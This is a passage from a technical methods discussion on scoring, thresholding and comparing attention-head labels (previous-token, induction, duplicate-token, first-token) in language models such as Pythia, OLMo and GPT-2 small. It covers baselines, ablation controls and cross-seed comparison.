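This is because the reported ratios use a measured baseline, not the constant in the formula. A table for a smaller model in the same paper lists each head's baseline, labelled as attention to "uniform-other" positions, and the values differ between heads, which they would not if the baseline were constant. A companion paper, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026), defines selectivity with the same "uniform-other" baseline. It also reports that the baseline in Pythia 1B's earliest checkpoints was too small for 16-bit numbers to represent,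 which left some ratios undefined. The constant 1/255, about 0.004, is far too large to cause that problem.

The two baselines give similar results for weak heads and completely different ones for strong heads. The following figures assume that a head spreads the rest of its attention evenly over the other 255 positions:

| Attention to the target | Ratio from the printed formula | Ratio to measured attention elsewhere |
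|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 26 | 28 |
| 0.50 | 128 | 255 |
| 0.90 | 230 | 2,295 |
| 0.99 | 252 | 25,245 |
| 0.999 | 255 | 254,745 |

With the measured baseline, raising the attention from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the ratio by ten, although the head's behaviour barely changes. In Pythia 1B, the highest previous-token ratio is 98 million and the third-highest is 770, but on the same assumption these correspond to almost 100% and about 75% of the attention. The ratios exaggerate the differences between strong heads, so the finding that each of three models has exactly one extreme previous-token head is less striking than it seems.

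An attention sink can also inflate the ratio if the baseline leaves out the first position. Suppose a head gives 0.899 to the first token, 0.100 to the previous token and 0.001 to all other tokens combined. Its previous-token ratio is about 28 if the baseline includes the first position and about 25,400 if it doesn't. Printing the raw attention next to the ratio would remove this uncertainty.

### Cuts at 30, 50 and 100 times the baseline

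*Spectral Probe-Circuits* assigns a head to its highest-scoring class if the ratio is at least 30. To select heads for ablation (setting their output to zero), it requires a ratio of at least 50 for induction heads and 100 for previous-token heads. The cutoff is higher for previous-token heads because their ratios are larger. These three cutoffs are less strict than they sound. In a 256-token sequence, they correspond to about 11%, 16% and 28% of a head's attention if it spreads the rest evenly.

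The cut of 50 came from an experiment on Pythia 410M. Eleven of its 384 heads had an induction ratio of at least 50, and removing them reduced the model's accuracy on the repeated pairs from 3.7% to 0. Removing only the eight heads with ratios of at least 100 left 0.1%. The paper then checked the cut on three models with about a billion active parameters:

| Model | Accuracy before | Heads at 50 or more | Accuracy without them | Effect of other cuts |
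|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 3 | 0.25% | Six heads at 30 or more: 0.05% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 3 | 0.05% | Two heads at 100 or more: 0.05% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 4 | 0.00% | Same four heads at 30 or more |

Choosing a cutoff by its effect on the model is better than choosing a round number, because it connects the label to something the heads do. However, these models rarely get the answer right to begin with. OLMo 1B went from 20 correct answers out of 2,000 to one. That drop is enough to show an effect, but too small to distinguish a good cutoff from a slightly better one.

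In the smaller model, a poorly placed cutoff could have split a group of heads that work together. The model had learned to retrieve a codeword from earlier in the text, and four heads in its first layer attended to the codeword with ratios of 42, 43, 76 and 95. No other head in that layer exceeded 18. Removing all four reduced accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing any one of them left it at 60% or higher. A cutoff of 50 would have kept only two of the four, while a cutoff of 30 would have kept all four and excluded the rest of the layer.

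#### A noise level for each model

A threshold can also come from a null distribution, which is the distribution of scores when there is no effect to detect. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* repeats the induction measurement 500 times per model with randomly chosen target positions and takes the 99th percentile as the noise level.

Roughly 71 of Pythia 410M's heads (about 18.5%) exceed this noise level for induction, but only 11 have a ratio of at least 50. The other 60 or so attend to the target more than to a random position, but most would be poor examples of induction heads. The noise level is therefore a good minimum requirement for a label, but a list of specialised heads needs a higher threshold.

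#### Comparison with random heads

Removing any group of heads may damage a model, so an ablation needs a control. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* removes the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, excluding the labelled heads. In a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, removing six selected heads reduced accuracy from 16.1% to 0.85%, while removing the control heads reduced it to 10.6%. Three of the six turned out to be previous-token heads, and removing any one of them alone lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. Removing any one of the other three, which were induction heads, lowered it by 5 to 10 points, so the group's large effect doesn't justify giving all six heads the same label.

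One random control group isn't always enough. In Pythia 1B, removing one such group raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%. Eight further groups gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28.30%, with an average of 8.02%, and the paper found no consistent explanation. It recommends using at least five random groups when a control has a large or unexpected effect.

The result of an ablation also depends on the task. In another companion paper, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) applied the previous-token cut of 100 to the same three models and tested them on the IOI task. Removing the labelled heads lowered accuracy by 82 points in Pythia 1B, but raised it by 6 points in OLMo 1B and 26 in OLMoE. On the repeated random pairs, removing previous-token heads had brought all three models close to zero. A cut that an ablation supports on one task may therefore select heads that aren't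 needed for another.

### When most heads attend to the first token

Giving each head only its highest-scoring label works badly in models with strong attention sinks. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* describes a model as sink-dominated when at least 70% of its heads fall into the first-token class, and 78% do in OLMo 1B. In a 256-token sequence, a head can reach a ratio of 30 with only about 11% of its attention on the first token if the rest is spread evenly. That is much less than the average of 0.3 that Barbero and colleagues require for a sink head.

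In such models, a head labeled as a first-token head can also have other functions. L11H14 in Pythia 410M has a first-token ratio of 287 and an induction ratio of 124, so the highest-score rule labels it a first-token head. Removing it halves the model's accuracy on repeated pairs. The paper therefore selects induction heads by their induction ratio alone.

However, it keeps the highest-score rule for previous-token heads, which can exclude heads that pass the cut. Suppose a head gives 0.56 of its attention to the first token, 0.40 to the previous token and the rest to other positions. If the baseline is the average attention to all positions other than the target, the head's previous-token ratio is 170, well above the cut of 100. But its first-token ratio is higher, at about 325, so it doesn't count as a previous-token head.

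Labels can also change with the query position. The paper repeated its classification of the 124-million-parameter model at five positions between 50 and 255. Seven of the nine previous-token heads and 11 of the 14 heads that attend to the current token kept their label at all five. About one in five of these labels depended on which row the researcher read. Averaging over many rows, as the previous-token score does, avoids this problem.

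### A worked labelling

Suppose we want a list of GPT-2 small's previous-token heads on random tokens, and we decide in advance that a head must give the previous token at least 0.40 of its attention on average. The scores below are Yamagiwa and colleagues' averages over 128 sequences. They published no standard deviations, so we assume a standard deviation of 0.06 between sequences for every head.

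The uncertainty of each average is then about ±0.010 (1.96 × 0.06/√128). The second-to-last column gives the share of individual sequences on which the head would score above 0.40 if scores were normally distributed.

| Head | Average | 95% interval | Sequences above 0.40 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4H11 | 0.988 | 0.978–0.998 | 100% | yes |
| L3H7 | 0.533 | 0.523–0.543 | 99% | yes |
| L6H8 | 0.490 | 0.480–0.500 | 93% | yes |
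| L2H2 | 0.485 | 0.475–0.495 | 92% | yes |
| L5H6 | 0.422 | 0.412–0.432 | 64% | yes |
| L3H2 | 0.408 | 0.398–0.418 | 55% | borderline |
| L2H9 | 0.362 | 0.352–0.372 | 26% | no |
| L3H8 | 0.344 | 0.334–0.354 | 18% | no |

The interval and the share of sequences measure different things. More sequences would narrow the interval and eventually put L3H2 on one side of the cut, but its score would still fall below 0.40 on nearly half of them. L5H6 gets a clear "yes" for its average, but its score still falls below the cut on about a third of sequences.

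The next step is to move the cut and count again. A cut at 0.45 labels four heads, and a cut at 0.35 labels seven. With the duplicate-token scores, the count stays at two for all three cuts. A published version of the result could read:

> On 128 repeated random sequences of 200 tokens, five heads in GPT-2 small had an average previous-token score clearly above the cutoff of 0.40: L4H11, L3H7, L6H8, L2H2 and L5H6. L3H2 was borderline at 0.408 (95% interval 0.398–0.418), and the highest-scoring head below the cutoff was L2H9 at 0.362. The standard deviation between sequences was 0.06. Seven heads would get the label with a cutoff of 0.35, and four with a cutoff of 0.45.

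A reader who prefers a different cutoff can use this statement to see which labels would change. With the full table of 144 scores, the reader could also apply any other labeling rule, and the table takes up less space than most figures of attention patterns.

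## Comparing scores between models and training checkpoints

Head scores are comparable only if they come from the same kind of measurement. A head that has learned nothing scores about 0.14 for attention to the previous token on 20-token sentences, because it has few other tokens to attend to. The same score on 200-token sequences reflects a real preference for the previous token. This difference matters most for weak heads and early checkpoints, where most scores are low.

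### The score of a head with no preference

Under a causal mask, a head with no preference gives $1/k$ of its attention to the previous token when it reads the $k$-th token of a text. For a text of $n$ tokens, the average starts at the second token:

$$b(n) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k=2}^{n}\frac{1}{k} \approx \frac{\ln n - 0.42}{n-1}$$

For four tokens, this is (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/3, or 0.36. It falls to about 0.07 for 50 tokens and 0.025 for 200.

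To correct a score for this baseline, suppose that a head gives a share $m$ of its attention to the previous token and spreads the rest evenly over all available positions. Its score is then $s = m + (1-m)\,b$, which gives

$$m = \frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

The last column of the table applies this to a score of 0.15.

| Tokens in the text | No-preference score, all rows | No-preference score, last row only | Extra attention behind a score of 0.15 |
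|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.214 | 0.100 | none |
| 20 | 0.137 | 0.050 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.071 | 0.020 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.14 |

The correction hardly affects strong heads. A score of 0.90 becomes 0.88 on 20 tokens and stays at 0.90 on 200.

When texts differ in length, $b$ has to be computed for each text and then averaged. If half the texts have 10 tokens and half have 90, the baseline is 0.13, almost twice the value for a text of the average length, 50 tokens.

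Scores can also fall below the baseline. A head that always attends to the first position scores $1/(n-1)$, because the first position is the previous token only for the second token. On 20 tokens that is 0.05, well below 0.137, so the formula for $m$ gives a negative number, which is a sign that the head prefers some other target.

For the duplicate-token score on a sequence of $P$ random tokens repeated once, the baseline is the average of $1/k$ for $k$ from $P+1$ to $2P$, or about $0.69/P$. This is 0.027 for $P = 25$ and 0.007 for $P = 100$, so the same weak score is higher relative to the baseline on the longer sequence.

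Heads start training close to these baselines. Xu followed L4H4, which later became the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B. At the four earliest checkpoints, its attention to the induction target was 1.0 times the baseline. The ratio fell to 0.2 after 0.5 billion tokens of training, then reached 172 by 6.3 billion. A previous-token curve on short sentences would start near 0.14 instead of 0, so a cutoff of 0.10 would label nearly every head in the untrained model as a previous-token head.

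### Other settings to hold equal

Scores are comparable only if they use the same rows of the attention pattern as well as the same sequence length. Hoogland and colleagues use only the last row, on random sequences of 16 to 64 tokens. If all those lengths are equally common, a head that attends equally to every available token scores 0.029. Averaging over all rows of the same sequences would raise its score to about 0.09.

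A BOS token adds a row to the attention matrix and often acts as an attention sink, so either all the models should get one or none should. This makes the inputs match, but the models may still respond differently if only some were trained with a BOS token.

Differences between tokenisers affect scores on both ordinary text and random tokens. When a tokeniser splits more words in ordinary text, a head that links word pieces has more chances to attend to the previous token. The text also contains more tokens, which lowers the baseline. With random tokens, the same range of IDs can cover different parts of two vocabularies. Yamagiwa and colleagues drew from IDs 0 to 20,000, but Hoogland and colleagues' model has a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens. Drawing 100 tokens from 5,000 produces at least one accidental repeat in about 63% of sequences, compared with 22% for the larger range. It is safer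 to draw tokens from the same frequency band in each model and remove accidental repeats.

### When previous-token attention appears

Hoogland and colleagues published training curves for individual heads in their small two-layer model. They estimated how freely the weights can change without raising the loss, and divided training into stages at the points where this estimate plateaued.

In the first 900 steps, the model learned which tokens tend to follow others. Removing its position embeddings made almost no difference, so position-driven heads could not yet have contributed much. From step 900 to 6,500, the embeddings became useful, and previous-token attention rose slightly in some first-layer heads. The main rise came between steps 6,500 and 17,000, in the two heads that became part of the induction circuit. The induction heads mostly developed after step 8,500. Four further training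 runs went through the same first four stages, but that check did not cover the previous-token curves.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) tested whether the timing holds across random seeds. A seed sets a model's random starting weights, among other things, so comparing models that differ only in their seed shows how much of a result is due to chance. Trott scored nine seeds of each of four Pythia models (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) at 16 checkpoints. The input was sentences from ten English stories, and the score was the average over every token after the first.

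In all four model sizes, the highest previous-token score rose sharply at around 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher peaks. The short-sentence baseline raises the left end of these curves, but it can't explain the differences between models because they all read the same sentences.

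This is good evidence for a regular onset within the Pythia family, but the 2-billion-token figure may not apply to other training setups. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that how many tokens it takes for induction heads to appear depends on the batch size and context length. The results were stable over three seeds. Previous-token heads supply induction heads with information, so the timing of previous-token heads may depend on the same settings, though the study didn't measure it. Pythia models all use batches of about 2 million tokens, which would help explain why their onsets agree so well.

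In Xu's results, three larger models also differ widely in the checkpoint at which they first have at least 30 previous-token heads, using a cutoff of 30 times the baseline.

| Model | Heads in the model | Last checkpoint before the milestone | First checkpoint at the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 1.1 billion tokens | 6.3 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 52 billion | 117 billion |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | none available | 20 billion |

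The table's figures look more precise than they are, mainly because they depend on which checkpoints were chosen. OLMoE's earliest public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so its heads could have formed at any time before that. Thirty heads are 23% of the heads in Pythia 1B but only 12% in each of the other two models. The 30-head milestone also comes well after the first strong head. In all three models, the strongest previous-token head had formed within the first 2.1% of training, which is about 64 billion tokens for OLMo. We can't tell from the table what caused the differences between the models, because they also differ in training data and architecture and each has only one training run.

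#### A previous-token curve as a control

A rise in previous-token attention can look like the growth of a more specific ability. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that help a model interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb". One head in Pythia 14M directed an average of 0.76 of the ambiguous word's attention to the clarifying word, and its score rose during training as the model got better at separating the meanings.

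In these sentences, however, the clarifying word was always the previous token. Rivière and Trott therefore measured each head's general attention to previous tokens and subtracted it. They also put words such as "kind of" between the clarifying word and the word it clarified, and changed the clarifying word's part of speech. The heads in Pythia 14M were not robust to these changes, while several in the 410-million-parameter model kept attending to the clarifying word.

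### Whether heads keep their roles

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracks circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Its previous-token and duplicate-token scores are the usual diagonal averages. The paper doesn't give the length of the repeated sequence used for the duplicate-token score, so readers can't calculate that score's baseline.

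The published training curves cover four other types of head, so they don't show when previous-token or duplicate-token heads appeared. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most of the models, which fits Trott's later timing for previous-token attention.

Tigges and colleagues used the duplicate-token score mainly to classify heads in the IOI circuit. They counted a head that fed the repeated-name signal as an induction or duplicate-token head if its score for that type was above average, then checked its attention by hand. The manual check was necessary because most heads score near zero, so even a head with a low score can be above average. Yamagiwa and colleagues' top-ten list implies that the average duplicate-token score in GPT-2 small is at most 0.034. At least six heads exceed that, and three of them give less than 5% of their attention to copies.

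Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia 160M, L4H6 began copying names into the output after about 4 billion training tokens and stopped at about 30 billion. L5H9, which predicts the next item in series such as days of the week, weakened near the end of training while L11H0 took on the same role.

The circuit's method changed much less. At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect at each of three steps came from the expected types of head. The shares stayed mostly above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output, and didn't shift suddenly when individual heads changed roles. But the measure for the first step combines induction and duplicate-token heads, so the share could stay the same even if one type took over from the other. Models do differ in which of these types they use. The IOI circuit in Pythia 160M has no duplicate-token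 heads, unlike the circuits in larger Pythia models.

Xu's more recent work tracks duplicate-token heads directly. In OLMoE, L3H15 was a duplicate-token head at every checkpoint from 20 billion tokens to the end of training, scoring 152 to 181 times the baseline. If it spread the rest of its attention evenly, it put about 37% to 42% of its attention on the earlier copy of the token. Two other heads in OLMoE started as strong induction heads and became duplicate-token heads. One of them, L6H1, fell from 156 times the baseline to 1 times on the induction measure and reached 226 times on the duplicate-token measure.

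L6H1 still helped predict repeated pairs of tokens at the end of training, when removing it lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points from about 5%. Removing induction heads that had turned into attention sinks had almost no effect. A falling score can therefore mean that a head has taken on a different role in the same mechanism. Only OLMoE showed the change from induction to duplicate-token attention, so it may be specific to that model or even to that training run.

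Previous-token heads were fairly stable in the two models with an ordinary architecture. Each model lost fewer than ten of these heads after they had formed. More of them changed in OLMoE, which sends each token through only some of its components. These results and those of Tigges and colleagues support the view that a model's abilities are more stable than the roles of its heads, but how much the roles change depends on the type of head and the model.

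### Why head numbers don't carry over

The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Each head adds its own output to the residual stream, so swapping the weights of heads 3 and 11 would leave the model's predictions unchanged. Which head becomes the previous-token head depends on the random starting weights. If someone retrained GPT-2 small and a previous-token head formed in layer 4 again, it would have a one-in-twelve chance of being L4H11.

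*Spectral Probe-Circuits* gives an example: six seeds of its small codeword-retrieval model each used different heads for the task.

The layer number carries some information because layers run in a fixed order. Head numbers are also meaningful between checkpoints of one training run, because each checkpoint continues from the weights of the last.

Researchers can compare heads across seeds by matching their attention patterns. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) used different seeds to train up to 50 copies of each of several small models and five copies of GPT-2 small's architecture. They used cosine similarity to compare each head's patterns with those of every head in the same layer of another copy, and kept the best match. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity of these matches was close to 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the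 fifth. Heads in the deeper models were noticeably more consistent when trained with a different form of weight decay, which limits the growth of weights during training.

Matches also got worse as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Bali and colleagues attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens, but part of it follows from the causal mask. The cosine similarity between a perfect previous-token head and a head with no preference is

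$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}}$$

Two heads with nothing in common can have a similarity of 0.68 on a 5-token prompt and 0.30 on a 50-token prompt. The similarity is higher on short prompts because the heads can differ little in the first few rows of the attention pattern. A fair comparison needs prompts of equal length, preferably long ones.

### What to compare instead

Sorting each model's scores from highest to lowest keeps the scores but discards which head each one came from. Two GPT-2 small models trained from different seeds could have the same sorted list even if the scores belong to different heads. With several seeds, averaging the lists rank by rank gives a typical curve, and the spread at each rank shows how much the scores vary by seed.

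The highest score alone is a poor way to compare models with different numbers of heads. Trott compared the highest score in Pythia 14M, which has 24 heads, with the highest in Pythia 410M, which has 384. The highest of 384 scores tends to exceed the highest of 24 even if the heads are equally specialised, so the higher values in larger models may partly reflect the number of heads. Comparing the top 5% of heads in each model would reduce this problem.

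The number of heads above a stated cutoff should be reported with the model's total number of heads, since the ten heads above 0.33 in GPT-2 small are 7% of its heads, but ten would be under 3% in Pythia 410M. The same cutoff can work for a whole training run if the baseline stays stable. In Pythia 1B, Xu found that the noise level for induction stayed between 1.45 and 2.08 times the baseline at five checkpoints, so the cutoff didn't need adjusting.

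A head's depth can be compared between models by its absolute layer, which shows how many earlier layers it can use the output of, or by its relative depth, which adjusts for the number of layers in each model. Layer 4 of GPT-2 small's 12 layers is about a third of the way up, which corresponds to layer 8 in a 24-layer model. In GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues found duplicate-token heads mainly in early layers and previous-token heads mainly in middle ones.

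In Trott's study, the depth at which previous-token heads formed was less consistent across seeds than the timing. In Pythia 14M, the strongest of these heads usually formed in layer 3 or 4 by the paper's numbering, but depth was only weakly consistent across model sizes. Dividing previous-token attention by attention to the current token left the timing results essentially unchanged but altered the depth results. A claim about where these heads occur should therefore hold under more than one score.

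| Comparison | Match heads by number? | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints of one run | yes | Each head's score, along with the sorted list to catch heads exchanging roles |
| Seeds of one model | no | Sorted scores, counts above a cutoff, layers |
| Sizes within a family | no | Scores at equal percentiles, shares above a cutoff, absolute and relative depth |
| Different families | no | The same, with inputs matched for token frequency and length |

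For the last two rows, a difference between models means little unless it is larger than the difference between seeds. If a model has only one public training run, as OLMo 1B does, the variation between seeds of a smaller model can serve as a rough estimate.
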